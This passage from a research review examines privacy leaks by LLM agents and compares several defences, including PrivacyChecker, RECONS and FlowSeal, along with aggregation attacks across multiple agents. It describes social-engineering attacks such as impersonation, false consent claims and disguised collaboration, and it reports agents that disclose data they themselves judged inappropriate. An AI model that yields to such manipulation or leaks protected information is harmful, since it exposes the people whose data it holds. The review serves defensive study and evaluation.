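The remedy in this study is PrivacyChecker, the filter described earlier, implemented as a single prompt. It requires the acting model to write "yes" or "no" and a short reason for each flow of information before writing the message. An organisation can add its own guidelines, for instance from health privacy law. For the reply to Marco, the model should list a flow of unpublished sales figures from Priya to Marco, mark it "no" and drop the first sentence.

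On the 493 cases in PrivacyLens, this reduced leaks from 33.1 to 8.3 per cent with GPT-4o and from 36.1 to 7.3 per cent with DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o's helpfulness fell slightly, from 2.69 to 2.45 out of 3. A smaller model, Qwen3-14B, had a leak rate of 15.9 per cent when it wrote down its verdicts on the flows and 30.6 per cent when it judged them without stating its verdicts.

Wang, Yu and colleagues read all 36 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 still leaked. In 18, the model listed the flow but wrongly labelled it appropriate. In 11, it labelled the flow inappropriate but disclosed the information anyway. It missed the flow in three cases, and the other four resulted from unstable scoring.

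In another test, agents used working Gmail and Notion tools. With OpenAI's o3 model and no PrivacyChecker, the leak rate was 26.3 per cent, compared with 17.4 per cent when the benchmark supplied a fixed history. The live runs contained failed and repeated searches, which sometimes returned a confidential document but missed the public one that the agent should have used. PrivacyChecker reduced the rate to between 5.3 and 8.7 per cent. Its prompt worked about equally well in the agent's general instructions, in the description of the mail tool or in a separate tool that the agent had to call before sending. In a small set of harder cases that involved three tools, 16.7 per cent still leaked.

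Newer models differ widely in how often they leak sensitive information. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested 15 agents on 117 tasks such as sending a colleague an update from a personal to-do list. Claude Opus 4.7 included all the required information in 81.2 per cent of tasks and leaked in 13.7 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro included it in 96.6 per cent and leaked in 98.3 per cent. A search program had selected tasks that made other models leak, so these rates don't estimate everyday risk, but they show that a model can do the work very well and still be very poor at withholding sensitive information.

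Goel and Gurevych tested a short instruction that told three of the models to name the recipient, and the norms that apply to that recipient, before writing. Among runs in which the agent didn't refuse the task, the leak rate fell on average from 51.7 to 16.2 per cent. The share of outputs with all the required information rose from 63.2 to 86.3 per cent. In the tests by Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, every measure that reduced violations also reduced usefulness. The results may differ because Goel and Gurevych's tasks give the agent all the relevant facts at the start, so greater caution can't stop it from finding them.

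### Redacting whatever looks sensitive

A separate filter doesn't rely on the acting model to notice sensitive information, but it may lack the context to decide what to remove. Goel and Gurevych had another model redact each draft before it was sent. Leaks fell from 37.7 to 10.2 per cent, but the share of outputs with all the required information also fell, from 63.3 to 22.5 per cent. The filter had no description of the task, so it removed between 1.3 and 2.0 items per draft, including some that the recipient needed.

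Redaction reduces task success much less when the filter has a list of what the task requires, as in the masking test by El Yagoubi and colleagues. In one passage, Ogundoyin and Ikram say that this study found a drop of 30 to 65 percentage points in task success, and in another they give the drop as 4.7 points. The smaller figure matches the study's own conclusion.

*ToolMinimize* (2026) takes the list of fields a tool needs from the tool's description. It intercepts each tool call after the agent fills in the arguments and before the tool runs. A developer can mark the minimum fields the tool needs, and without such marks the program uses the usual distinction between required and optional fields. For a room-booking tool, the developer could mark the meeting time as necessary and the reason for somebody's absence as unnecessary. This suits tools with separate fields better than email, where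 the whole message may be a single required argument.

### How far a value travels

A filter that ignores recipients also misses an effect of adding agents to a system. In October 2026, Ogundoyin and Ikram reported tests of 485 scenarios from El Yagoubi and colleagues' benchmark, each run with six arrangements of agents. They tracked one protected value per scenario and recorded whether it reached any agent beyond the original two:

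| Arrangement | Scenarios in which the value reached an added agent |
|---|---|
| Two agents | 0%, because there are no added agents |
| Seven agents, with one coordinating the others | 34.4 to 38.6% |
| Four, seven or ten agents that all talk to one another | 43.1 to 47.8% |
| Seven agents in a hierarchy | 49.9 to 52.2% |

The ranges cover runs with and without an attacker. Disclosure to added agents rose from 0 to as much as 52.2 per cent, while the share of scenarios with any unauthorised disclosure stayed between 60.6 and 62.8 per cent. The arrangement greatly changed who received leaked values, but had almost no effect on whether they leaked.

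The benchmark treats every added agent as unauthorised, because the scenarios' permissions stayed the same as the number of agents grew. In a real system, a developer who added a tax-specialist agent would probably let it see tax records. The benchmark measures how far information spreads, but it overstates how much of that spread anyone would object to.

No arrangement was consistently the worst. The results above come from the model Qwen3-32B and LangGraph, a software kit for building agents. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the value reached an added agent in 9.3 to 11.5 per cent of scenarios in the larger arrangements, compared with 57.1 to 65.8 per cent with GPT-5 mini. When the researchers kept Qwen3-32B but replaced LangGraph with another kit, AutoGen, the rate for the hierarchy fell from 49.9 to 24.7 per cent.

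The likely explanation is that the two kits pass information along differently. LangGraph keeps a shared state that later agents can read. In AutoGen, each agent has to repeat a value in a new message before the next agent can receive it. When a value could reach the added agents only through an intermediary, it did so in 60.3 per cent of LangGraph's runs and 2.8 per cent of AutoGen's. A diagram of which agents may talk to each other therefore doesn't reliably predict where a secret will end up, and a check has to look at the actual recipient of each message.

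### Detect, decide, transform

RECONS, the filter that Ogundoyin and Ikram built, does this in three stages.

The first stage detects protected values. Pattern matching finds items with a recognisable form, such as account numbers, and a small model trained for the task finds names and similar entities. A larger language model looks for information that can be recognised only by understanding the text, such as a hint that the company faces a lawsuit.

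The second stage checks a list of permissions for each field to see whether this recipient may receive the value. If so, the text passes unchanged.

The third stage transforms any value that the recipient is not allowed to receive. RECONS encrypts identifiers into strings of the same format, so that later software can still process them. It replaces each name with a consistent pseudonym and rewrites sensitive sentences. If none of these methods works, it deletes the value.

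In the reply to Marco, RECONS would have to detect that "4 per cent" is an unpublished sales figure, determine that only Alex and Priya may have it, and rewrite the sentence without it. RECONS can identify a recipient only for messages between agents and for reads from shared memory. For tool arguments, logs, files and final answers, it applies a fixed list of permitted fields instead.

The researchers tested RECONS on 405 scenarios that they hadn't used to tune it. Protected values appeared 34,884 times, and the permissions allowed only 303 of these appearances:

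| | Forbidden appearances that remained readable | Permitted appearances that remained readable |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 96.7% | Reported as 0% |
| Presidio, an open-source redaction tool | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Redaction of everything detected | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS with a fixed list instead of recipients | 29.81% | 100% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

The 0 per cent in the first row doesn't fit the paper's definition, since without a filter nothing would have removed the permitted values. The 96.7 per cent is a share of known appearances of forbidden values, not of tasks or messages.

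RECONS lets through slightly more forbidden values than blanket redaction does, but it keeps 94.1 per cent of permitted disclosures instead of 20.5 per cent. The size of this advantage is uncertain because all 303 permitted disclosures come from 10 scenarios. The fixed list, which ignores who the recipient is, kept every permitted disclosure and let through only 0.56 percentage points more of the forbidden ones than RECONS. Checking the recipient stopped about 190 more forbidden disclosures and blocked about 18 permitted ones. Most of the improvement over blanket redaction in this test therefore came from having a list of permissions at all. Checking the recipient would matter more in a system with many values that one agent may see and another may not.

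The researchers also tried a stricter rule that withholds a value if its recipient could pass it on to an unauthorised agent. In a development test, this rule would have blocked 14 of 17 permitted disclosures, mostly because recipients could have forwarded values that they never did forward, so the researchers left it out.

#### What the detector misses

RECONS let through 10,116 forbidden appearances of sensitive values. In 95.5 per cent of them, the detector had never flagged the value. A better list of permissions or a better rewriting method would not have helped in those cases, and any other filter with the same detector would miss them too.

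After filtering, 17.6 per cent of values such as names and addresses remained readable, compared with 55.7 per cent of values that are sensitive only because of their meaning, such as diagnoses and legal strategies. Detection also depended on where a value appeared. In a development test of values with a recognisable format, the detector found 85.3 per cent of those in messages between agents but only 39.2 per cent of those in tool arguments, where a bare number has no surrounding words to indicate what it is.

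Ogundoyin and Ikram scored how well the text kept its meaning, but didn't measure how many tasks the agents completed with the filter on. Blanket redaction scored 99.3 per cent and RECONS 83.5 per cent. The researchers suspect the score penalises changed wording more than missing information, so it is weak evidence of whether the agents could still do their work.

### Intercepting every outgoing call

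In September 2026, *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* addressed a problem that RECONS wasn't built for. An outsider who corresponds with an agent supplies part of the context the model uses to make privacy decisions. If the outsider presents a request as ordinary joint work, the model may not recognise that it is disclosing anything, and then an instruction to check for consent never takes effect. FlowSeal, the paper's defence, uses ordinary code to start the check on every outgoing call, however the model interprets the task.

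Before the agent begins, the owner of each sensitive record can register it by hand, or software can work out the entry from existing access lists. Each entry contains the record's owner, category and text, and the people who may receive it. Whenever the agent reads an email or a document, a taint tracker compares it with the registered records and notes which ones it contains. As a precaution, the tracker initially treats all registered records as if the agent had already read them.

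An interceptor then handles each call that would send or share something:

1. It extracts the recipient and the text from the call.
2. If the owner has listed the recipient as trusted, it lets the call through. If the owner has listed the recipient as untrusted, it blocks the call.
3. For anyone else, it collects the tracked records that this recipient may not have.
4. It gives those records and the outgoing text to a separate language model, the checker, which answers with one word, either SAFE or BLOCKED.
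5. If the answer is BLOCKED, the agent can rewrite the text or ask the owner for consent.

The checker receives none of the conversation, so an outsider who has persuaded the agent that a disclosure is legitimate can't present the same argument to the checker.

Suppose Alex's company has registered Priya's paragraph of sales figures, with Alex and Priya as permitted readers. The checker compares the agent's draft message to Marco with that paragraph and blocks the draft. The agent then revises the message to say only "The results come out on Friday", and the checker allows it. A policy check that compares reader sets would also have blocked the second version, because Priya's email is in the context. FlowSeal avoids this label creep by having a model judge whether the message contains the restricted material.

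Exact tracking can't easily replace such a judgement. *PACE* (2026), which also checks each tool call, explains that conventional taint tracking needs every step to pass labels on, but agents use many tools whose inner workings the tracker can't follow. PACE instead freezes each call's arguments and compares them with values whose origin it has already recorded. It refuses any call that uses a resource it can neither copy nor identify by version.

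#### What the theorem guarantees

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* includes a proof that FlowSeal protects confidentiality. It uses three labels, ordered ⊥ ⊑ agent ⊑ ⊤. Outside recipients have the label ⊥, registered records have ⊤, and the agent's context rises above ⊥ as soon as the agent reads a registered record. If ℓ(c) is the label of some content c and ℓ(d) is the label of its destination d, FlowSeal allows the content to go out only if

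ℓ(c) ⊑ ℓ(d) or check(c, d) = SAFE.

Once the agent has read a protected record, everything it writes has a label above ⊥. The first condition then fails for every outside recipient, so the checker's answer decides whether the text can be sent. By the theorem, nothing derived from a registered record can reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly answers SAFE.

The proof establishes that the agent can't skip the check, but it puts no limit on how often the check is wrong. The checker is itself a language model, and the paper names paraphrase as its main weakness. An outsider who influences what the agent writes can also influence the checker. The theorem covers only registered records and assumes that the tools work honestly. The paper leaves prompt injection to other defences.

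#### Leaks and completed work

The main tests used simulated mail, messaging and document tools. In each of 105 scenarios, run three times, an outsider tried to get one person's private information from an agent that was allowed to hold it. The attacks used impersonation, false claims of consent or requests disguised as routine collaboration. One new type of attack exploits what the agent leaves unchanged, so it is partly a problem of inference.

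An agent given an elaborate prompt that required it to verify consent leaked between 1.9 and 3.0 per cent of sensitive items under older attacks, but between 43.8 and 75.6 per cent under the three new types of attack. With FlowSeal, the leak rate was between 0.5 and 2.3 per cent under the new attacks and at most 3.3 per cent in any of the paper's simulated tests.

The researchers also switched off parts of FlowSeal and repeated one of the new attacks:

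| Configuration | Sensitive items leaked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| No interceptor | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Checker always answers SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Checker always answers BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0% |
| No privacy guidance for the agent | 8.8% | 74.4% |

The last row casts doubt on the paper's claim that the guidance isn't critical to security because the interceptor works without it. Leaks rose from 0.5 to 8.8 per cent when the guidance was missing, although the interceptor and the checker were both running. The guidance probably leads the agent to write fewer risky drafts, which gives the checker fewer chances to make a mistake. The 1.3 per cent in the row above is also odd, since a checker that blocks everything should prevent all leaks to unknown recipients. Either the scoring or some route around the check seems to account for about one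 percentage point, so small differences between low rates mean little.

FlowSeal completed 72.4 per cent of ordinary tasks, nearly as many as the best of the five other defences, which completed 75.9 per cent but leaked far more. However, none of these tasks required sensitive information. In a separate test, the recipient had a legitimate need for the information and the owner was willing to consent. FlowSeal completed only 32.7 per cent of these disclosures, while the four other defences tested completed between 61.0 and 85.6 per cent. The agent with FlowSeal asked for consent less often, so many disclosures that the owner would have approved never took place. This is a serious drawback for an assistant whose job is to share records with the people who should have them.

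#### The live test

FlowSeal's developers then tested it on real Gmail and Notion accounts filled with invented data. They used the live benchmark by Wang, Yu and colleagues, added one of the new attacks and compared FlowSeal with PrivacyChecker. With PrivacyChecker, 34.7 per cent of the sensitive items reached the attacker's page, and 48 per cent of runs leaked at least one item. No sensitive items reached the page with FlowSeal, though a run cost about 5 cents instead of 4.

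PrivacyChecker failed because the attacker's page described the disclosure as legitimate, and the model adopted that description when it judged the flow. The agent could also ignore its verdict, which was only advice. PrivacyChecker's low leak rates in its own tests came from cases where nobody was trying to mislead the agent. The live test was small and counted only sensitive facts that appeared word for word on the page, so it would have missed a paraphrase that got past FlowSeal's checker.

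#### The missing comparison with FIDES

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* leaves out FIDES, the label-tracking design described earlier, which would have been an obvious system to compare. The paper's stated reasons are that FIDES serves a different purpose and doesn't fit the benchmark. The paper also states that FIDES relies entirely on the language model to enforce its policies, which would make it vulnerable to the new attacks. This conflicts with the description by Costa and colleagues, in which a policy engine outside the model checks the labels deterministically before each consequential call.

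If Priya's figures had the correct reader set, FIDES with a strict permitted-flow policy would not send them to Marco, however a request was worded. It would probably also block many harmless messages that FlowSeal's checker allows. No one has tested how the two compare under these attacks.

### Recognising a secret or recording that the agent read it

RECONS and FlowSeal both have to find restricted information in a piece of text, but they work from different inputs. RECONS has only the message and its general rules to identify "4 per cent" as sensitive. This is difficult because a sales figure looks like any other number, and most of the leaks that remained in its tests came from failures to recognise sensitive information. FlowSeal's checker has a much narrower task because it is given Priya's paragraph and only has to judge whether the message reveals any of it.

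That advantage disappears if nobody registered the paragraph. In one failed run, FlowSeal released a detail about a person's health because the detail wasn't in its store, so the checker had nothing to compare it with. A detector like the one in RECONS might have caught the detail, since it doesn't need an earlier record of the value.

The published leak rates, 29.25 per cent for one approach and 3.3 per cent for the other, don't show which is safer because the tests measure different things. RECONS's tests involve up to ten cooperating agents and measure how often known values remain readable. FlowSeal's tests involve one agent and an outsider trying to extract information, and they measure the share of sensitive items that the outsider obtains.

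An organisation could use both. Mail servers and document stores already hold senders, recipients and access lists, so software could register that material without anyone deciding whether it looks sensitive. A detector could then cover text that arrives without an owner, such as a user's typed message or a page from a tool that returns no access information. Neither paper tests this combination. Someone would still have to maintain the permissions, and the checks would still examine messages one at a time. The FlowSeal paper acknowledges that an attacker could split a protected fact across several messages, each of which passes the check on its own.

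## What can be inferred from messages that were each permitted

A protected fact can end up spread across several messages even if no attacker planned it. This happens when several agents each answer a harmless question and the recipient puts the answers together.

Suppose a company has 4,096 employees, and one of them has reported a manager for fraud. Only the compliance team may know who it was. Marco's agent asks three other agents about the report. One names the reporter's department, one of 16 of equal size. Another names the office, one of 8, and the third gives the month the reporter joined, one of 32. An answer that picks out one of n equally likely options carries log₂ n bits, and identifying one person among 4,096 takes log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits.

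| What Marco's agent knows | Bits | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Department | 4 | 256 |
| Office | 3 | 512 |
| Start month | 5 | 128 |
| Department and office | 7 | 32 |
| Department and start month | 9 | 8 |
| All three | 12 | 1 |

The last row holds if every combination of the three facts is equally common, so that each fits exactly one employee. If people were assigned to combinations at random, only about 37 per cent of them would be alone in theirs. If each department occupied a single office, knowing the office would not narrow the list, and eight candidates would remain. Even then, Marco could probably guess the reporter.

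Labels don't prevent this. If every employee may read each of the three answers, the join of their reader sets is still every employee, so a policy check would let an agent send all three in one message. The join is too lenient here, rather than too strict as in label creep, because the three answers together are more sensitive than any one of them. Somebody would have to give the combination a stricter label than the join does.

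In *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in agents, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) conclude that information flow control is the only mechanism they reviewed that covers both this kind of leakage and inference across sessions. That is plausible when an agent inside the system combines the answers, since the labels are still attached and a policy can refer to them. Information flow control doesn't help once Marco has the answers and combines them himself.

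### Classified databases

Designers of databases that hold both classified and unclassified records met this problem decades before language models. They called it inference when a user worked out a classified fact from unclassified ones, and aggregation when a collection was more sensitive than any item in it. An intelligence agency might treat each employee's phone number as unclassified but classify the whole directory, because it reveals the agency's size and structure.

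One remedy was to label the connection between items instead of the items themselves. Names and salaries can be unclassified while the table that links them is secret. This works for connections a designer anticipates, but users may also know relevant facts from elsewhere.

Statistical databases, such as a census, release totals while protecting individuals. Under a simple rule, the database refuses any query that covers fewer than, say, five people. Suppose a department has nine men and one woman. A user asks for the total salary of all ten, then for that of the men. Both queries satisfy the rule, and the difference between the answers is the woman's salary. Designers responded by keeping a history of each user's queries, limiting how much queries could overlap, or adding random noise to the answers. Tracking each user's queries fails if two users combine their results, and noise makes every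 answer less accurate.

### Harmless answers from several agents

In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested the same problem with language models. In one of their examples, the first agent can match customer numbers to names, the second can match customer numbers to purchases, and the third has information about insurance claims. A customer named John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, but has no claim for a heart condition. An attacker who questions all three agents can infer that John is watching for undiagnosed heart trouble.

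The study used 119 scenarios of this kind. Each had a sensitive conclusion and a harmless one, and reaching either required answers from several agents. Every agent held a different table, and no table contained either conclusion. The attacker, the model Qwen3-32B, sent one question at a time and received each answer before sending the next. Patil and colleagues gave it a correct plan for what to ask, so the results approximate the worst case and don't show how often an attacker would find such a plan alone.

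They tried six ways of having the agents decide whether to answer. In the table, the first number is the percentage of sensitive conclusions that the attacker failed to reach, and the second is the percentage of harmless conclusions that it reached:

| How the agents decide | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning about their own table | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
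| The same, with a list of sensitive combinations | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| The same, with the list and past queries | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Estimating what the questioner knows and wants | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Several votes by one agent, any of which can block | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Votes by all agents, with a shared history | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

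Ordinary mistakes could explain all of the apparent protection in the first row for Qwen3-32B and Gemini. With Qwen3-32B, the attacker failed to reach 31.1 per cent of the sensitive conclusions and the same share of the harmless ones. With Gemini, both failure rates were 34.1 per cent. Only GPT-5 clearly treated the sensitive questions differently.

Shared voting, in which any one agent could block an answer, gave the best balance for Gemini. But the attacker reached the harmless conclusion and failed to reach the sensitive one in only 61.8 per cent of the paired cases. The method also requires each agent to share its past questions and answers with all the others, which spreads the facts that the company had kept in separate tables. All the defences below the first row relied on a list of sensitive combinations, which a real company would have to write.

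Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for the same kind of leak in ordinary work between agents and found none. They tested whether an observer could recover a protected value from one channel that hadn't disclosed it, from two such channels, or from the combined views of two agents that each lacked it. Across 179,098 tests, a language model flagged 550 possible cases. A manual audit rejected all of them, 60 because one agent already had the value word for word.

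The two results are compatible. Patil and colleagues built scenarios in which the answers fit together and gave the attacker a plan. Ogundoyin and Ikram's agents weren't trying to reconstruct anything, and many of the protected values were details like account numbers, which can seldom be inferred from other facts. Their tests also combined at most two sources, whereas Marco's agent needs all three answers to identify the reporter. Reconstruction is clearly possible when someone attempts it, but there is little evidence that it often happens by accident.

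### Bounds on the total

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ask how much a chain of agents can reveal if each agent reveals only a little. Agent i has a secret Sᵢ, receives the previous agent's output and produces its own output Oᵢ. Mutual information, written I(X; Y), is the average number of bits that seeing X reveals about Y. If I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ εᵢ for every agent in a chain of N, they prove that

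I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ 2^(N−1)ε₁ + 2^(N−2)ε₂ + … + ε_N.

With five agents and a limit of 0.1 bits each, this allows up to 3.1 bits. The proof assumes that the secrets are independent, that each agent learns about earlier secrets only through the output it receives, and that the observer sees only the final output.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri interpret the formula as showing that leakage grows exponentially along the chain, but an upper bound can't show that. Their own assumptions in fact give a much lower limit. Consider the last agent first:

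I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) = I(O_N; S_N) + I(O_N; S₁, …, S_{N−1} | S_N).

The first term is at most ε_N. The second is at most I(O_{N−1}; S₁, …, S_{N−1}), because anything the last agent knows about the earlier secrets reached it through O_{N−1}. Repeating the step for each earlier agent gives

I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_N,

which is 0.5 bits for the five agents. Under these assumptions, then, limits on individual agents do add up to a limit on the whole chain.

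The experiments don't establish the stronger claim. With one model on medical questions, measured leakage rose from 0.49 for two agents to 1.05 for five. But this figure averages what each agent's output reveals about that agent's own secret, whereas the theorem concerns what the final output reveals about all the secrets. The proposed remedy, which penalises such leakage during training, reduced the figure for five agents from 1.05 to 0.14, while the share of harmless questions answered correctly fell from 87 to 81 per cent. The models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and the secrets in this test included private prompts and routing information.

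The theorem does not cover an observer who sees several messages, and this is the more serious danger. Suppose one agent sends Marco a random whole number from 0 to 99, say 37. Another adds the same number to Priya's 4 per cent, drops any hundreds, and sends him 41. Neither number alone reveals anything about the sales figures, since each is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 99 whatever they are, but subtracting 37 from 41 gives 4. No limit on how much a single message may reveal, however low, could prevent this. Agents are unlikely to do this by chance, but "three points more than last quarter" and "last quarter was 1 per cent" can be combined in much the same way to give 4 per cent.

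Recipients who collude can also infer sensitive information from messages that were each permitted. According to Ogundoyin and Ikram, Biswas and colleagues (2025) combined mutual information with a measure of how much an observer's guess improves and a measure based on differential privacy, and showed that leakage increases with collusion and with the depth of the arrangement of agents. Ogundoyin and Ikram add that this result does not address which recipients have permission to see the data.

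### Refusals, offers and unchanged text

A recipient can also learn protected information from a reply that contains no protected text. If Marco's agent asks whether sales rose by 2 per cent, then 3, then 4, and Alex's agent answers "no" twice and then declines to comment, the refusal confirms the 4 per cent figure. A company can avoid this by having its agents refuse every such question, whatever the true answer, but then the agents can't correct a harmful rumour.

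Classified databases had a similar problem. If a user without clearance tried to add a flight whose number already belonged to a secret flight, an error message would reveal that the secret flight existed. Some databases therefore accepted the entry and kept two records under one number, each visible at a different clearance level, which meant that some users saw false information.

Agents often reveal protected information instead of refusing. Ogundoyin and Ikram scripted conversations in which one agent sometimes asked another to confirm, deny or repeat a particular value. The agents revealed the protected value in 25.9 per cent of those turns, compared with between 0.9 and 2.7 per cent of other turns. A refusal can also give information away, but Patil and colleagues' scores record only whether the attacker reached the sensitive conclusion, so a refusal that merely narrowed the possibilities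 counts as complete protection.

In a negotiation, the pattern of offers can reveal a secret limit. Suppose Alex's agent may pay a supplier at most £10,000 and must keep that limit secret. It offers £8,000, then £9,000, £9,500 and £9,750. Each increase is half the one before, so the offers approach £10,000, and the supplier's agent can work out the limit. A fixed schedule of offers that ignores the limit would hide it better, but might end in no deal or a worse price. *MAGPIE*, the negotiation benchmark described earlier, found that GPT-5 leaked up to 35.1 per cent of the sensitive information and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 50.7 per cent.

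The text an agent leaves unchanged can be just as informative as the text it corrects. Marco's agent might send a draft that says sales rose by 4 per cent and ask Alex's agent to correct any mistakes. If Alex's agent fixes a date but leaves the figure unchanged, Marco can reasonably conclude that the figure is right. If the reply lists only the corrected date, a checker such as FlowSeal's has almost nothing to compare with Priya's email.

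An agent might also reveal a protected value through the pattern of its work, such as how many tools it calls or how long its replies are. Ogundoyin and Ikram compared 244 pairs of runs that differed only in the protected value and in which nobody had disclosed it. After five turns, a classifier could tell the two runs in a pair apart 56.6 per cent of the time, but after twenty turns it did no better than chance. They had always generated the two runs in the same order, which might account for the difference, so the test doesn't settle whether such a signal exists.

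### Whether coordination must reveal something

These cases suggest a general argument that agents can't work together without some leakage:

1. Agents coordinate on a private fact only if one of them would act differently if the fact were different.
2. The acting agent can respond to the fact only through something it receives or observes, such as a message, an offer or a refusal.
3. Anyone who sees the action and knows how the agent chooses can rule out the versions of the fact that would have led to a different action.
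4. Coordination on a private fact therefore reveals something about it.

If Priya's and Marco's agents agree to meet at 2 pm, Marco learns that Priya is free then. If he was free all day and the agents always take the earliest common time, he also learns that she was busy all morning. This is an implicit flow, which noninterference would forbid.

The argument is sound for an observer who meets the conditions in the third premise. An observer who doesn't know the agent's rule, or who sees an action that depends on many people's facts, may learn very little. More importantly, the argument doesn't show that the agents must reveal anything protected. Marco is allowed to know when Priya is busy, but not that she has a medical appointment. In Gupta and colleagues' scenarios, the agents can always reach the right decision without an inappropriate disclosure, whereas *MAGPIE* makes private information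 essential to the task. There are four main proposals for bringing agents closer to revealing only what the task requires.

#### Coarser answers

The simplest proposal is to give less precise answers. In the fraud case, the agents could name one of 4 divisions instead of one of 16 departments, one of 2 countries instead of one of 8 offices, and one of 4 periods instead of one of 32 months. The three answers would carry 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 bits and leave 128 candidates. However, someone with a good reason to ask may need the exact office. Coarse answers with different boundaries can also be combined to narrow the candidates further, as with a series of well-chosen yes-or-no questions.

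In Gupta and colleagues' tests with agents, supplying "unavailable from 10 to 11" in place of the medical details greatly reduced disclosure. It is less clear how coarse an answer has to be. Ogundoyin and Ikram's filter replaced "pending harassment lawsuit" with "pending legal matter", but their detector still counted the new phrase as a disclosure.

#### A budget on total disclosure

Differential privacy, a standard for releasing statistics about groups, limits how much any one person's record can affect an answer. For two databases D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible answers A, a method M satisfies the standard with parameter ε if

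P(M(D) ∈ A) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ A).

The privacy losses from separate answers add up to at most the sum of their ε values, so an organisation can cap the total and stop answering once it is reached. A headcount with ε = 0.1 needs random noise with an average size of about 10. Ten such counts have a total privacy loss of at most 1. An error of 10 hardly matters in a count of thousands, but it makes a count of five useless.

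Most of what agents tell one another is harder to fit into this scheme. An answer to "Which office does Priya work in?" is useful only if it depends heavily on Priya's record, and a small ε prevents that. The budget also has to cover every agent and session, and any recipients who might pool their answers. Lahjouji and Colaco describe an alternative in which the user specifies how accurate an answer must be and the program minimizes the privacy loss needed to achieve that accuracy. This suits an agent that has to make an important decision, but the total loss depends on what people ask for.

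They note that differential privacy and similar methods were designed for stored data and single releases, not for long interactions over changing data. Ogundoyin and Ikram's filter can add a related kind of noise to numbers, but this falls far short of a privacy budget covering everything an agent says. They tested the feature only on artificial values, because none of the protected attributes in their scenarios needed it.

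#### A record of what each recipient holds

A program could keep track of what it has already told each recipient and work out what the next answer would add. In the fraud case, it might require that at least 100 candidates remain. It would tell Marco's agent the department, which leaves 256, and then withhold the office, which would leave 32. The program needs a list of the facts worth protecting and a good estimate of what Marco knows from other sources. The record is also sensitive, because an attacker who obtained it would have everything in one place.

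Patil and colleagues ran the closest test with language models. Adding past queries to the list of sensitive combinations raised GPT-5's rate of protection from 75.9 to 92.1 per cent, but lowered Qwen3-32B's from 35.8 to 29.8. A record of past queries is therefore of little use to a model that can't reason well about it. Ordinary code could count the candidates more reliably when the facts are in tables, but not when they are in free text.

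When more than one organisation is involved, it isn't clear who would keep the record. Marco's agent could get the department from one company and the office from another, and neither company would see both answers.

#### Releasing only the result

Secure multi-party computation lets several people calculate a result without showing one another their inputs. Suppose Alex, Priya and Marco want to know the total of their budgets. Each splits their budget into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, keeps one and gives one to each colleague. Everyone adds up the three numbers they now hold and announces the sum. The announced sums add up to the total, but nobody has seen anyone else's budget.

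The method protects the inputs but not what people can infer from the result. Alex can subtract his own budget from the total to find Priya and Marco's combined budget, and if Marco tells him his budget, Alex also knows Priya's. The method also doesn't stop anyone from entering a false number. It requires a calculation that everyone has agreed on in advance, and running a large language model this way is far slower than running it normally.

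Researchers have used secure computation to search private documents for a language model, but this protects only the search, not what agents later say to one another. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri leave combining their method with secure inference to future work. Secure computation may be more practical in a small tool for one task, such as finding a time when two people are both free. The agent would still have to write the invitation, and could mention in it that Priya has a hospital appointment at ten.
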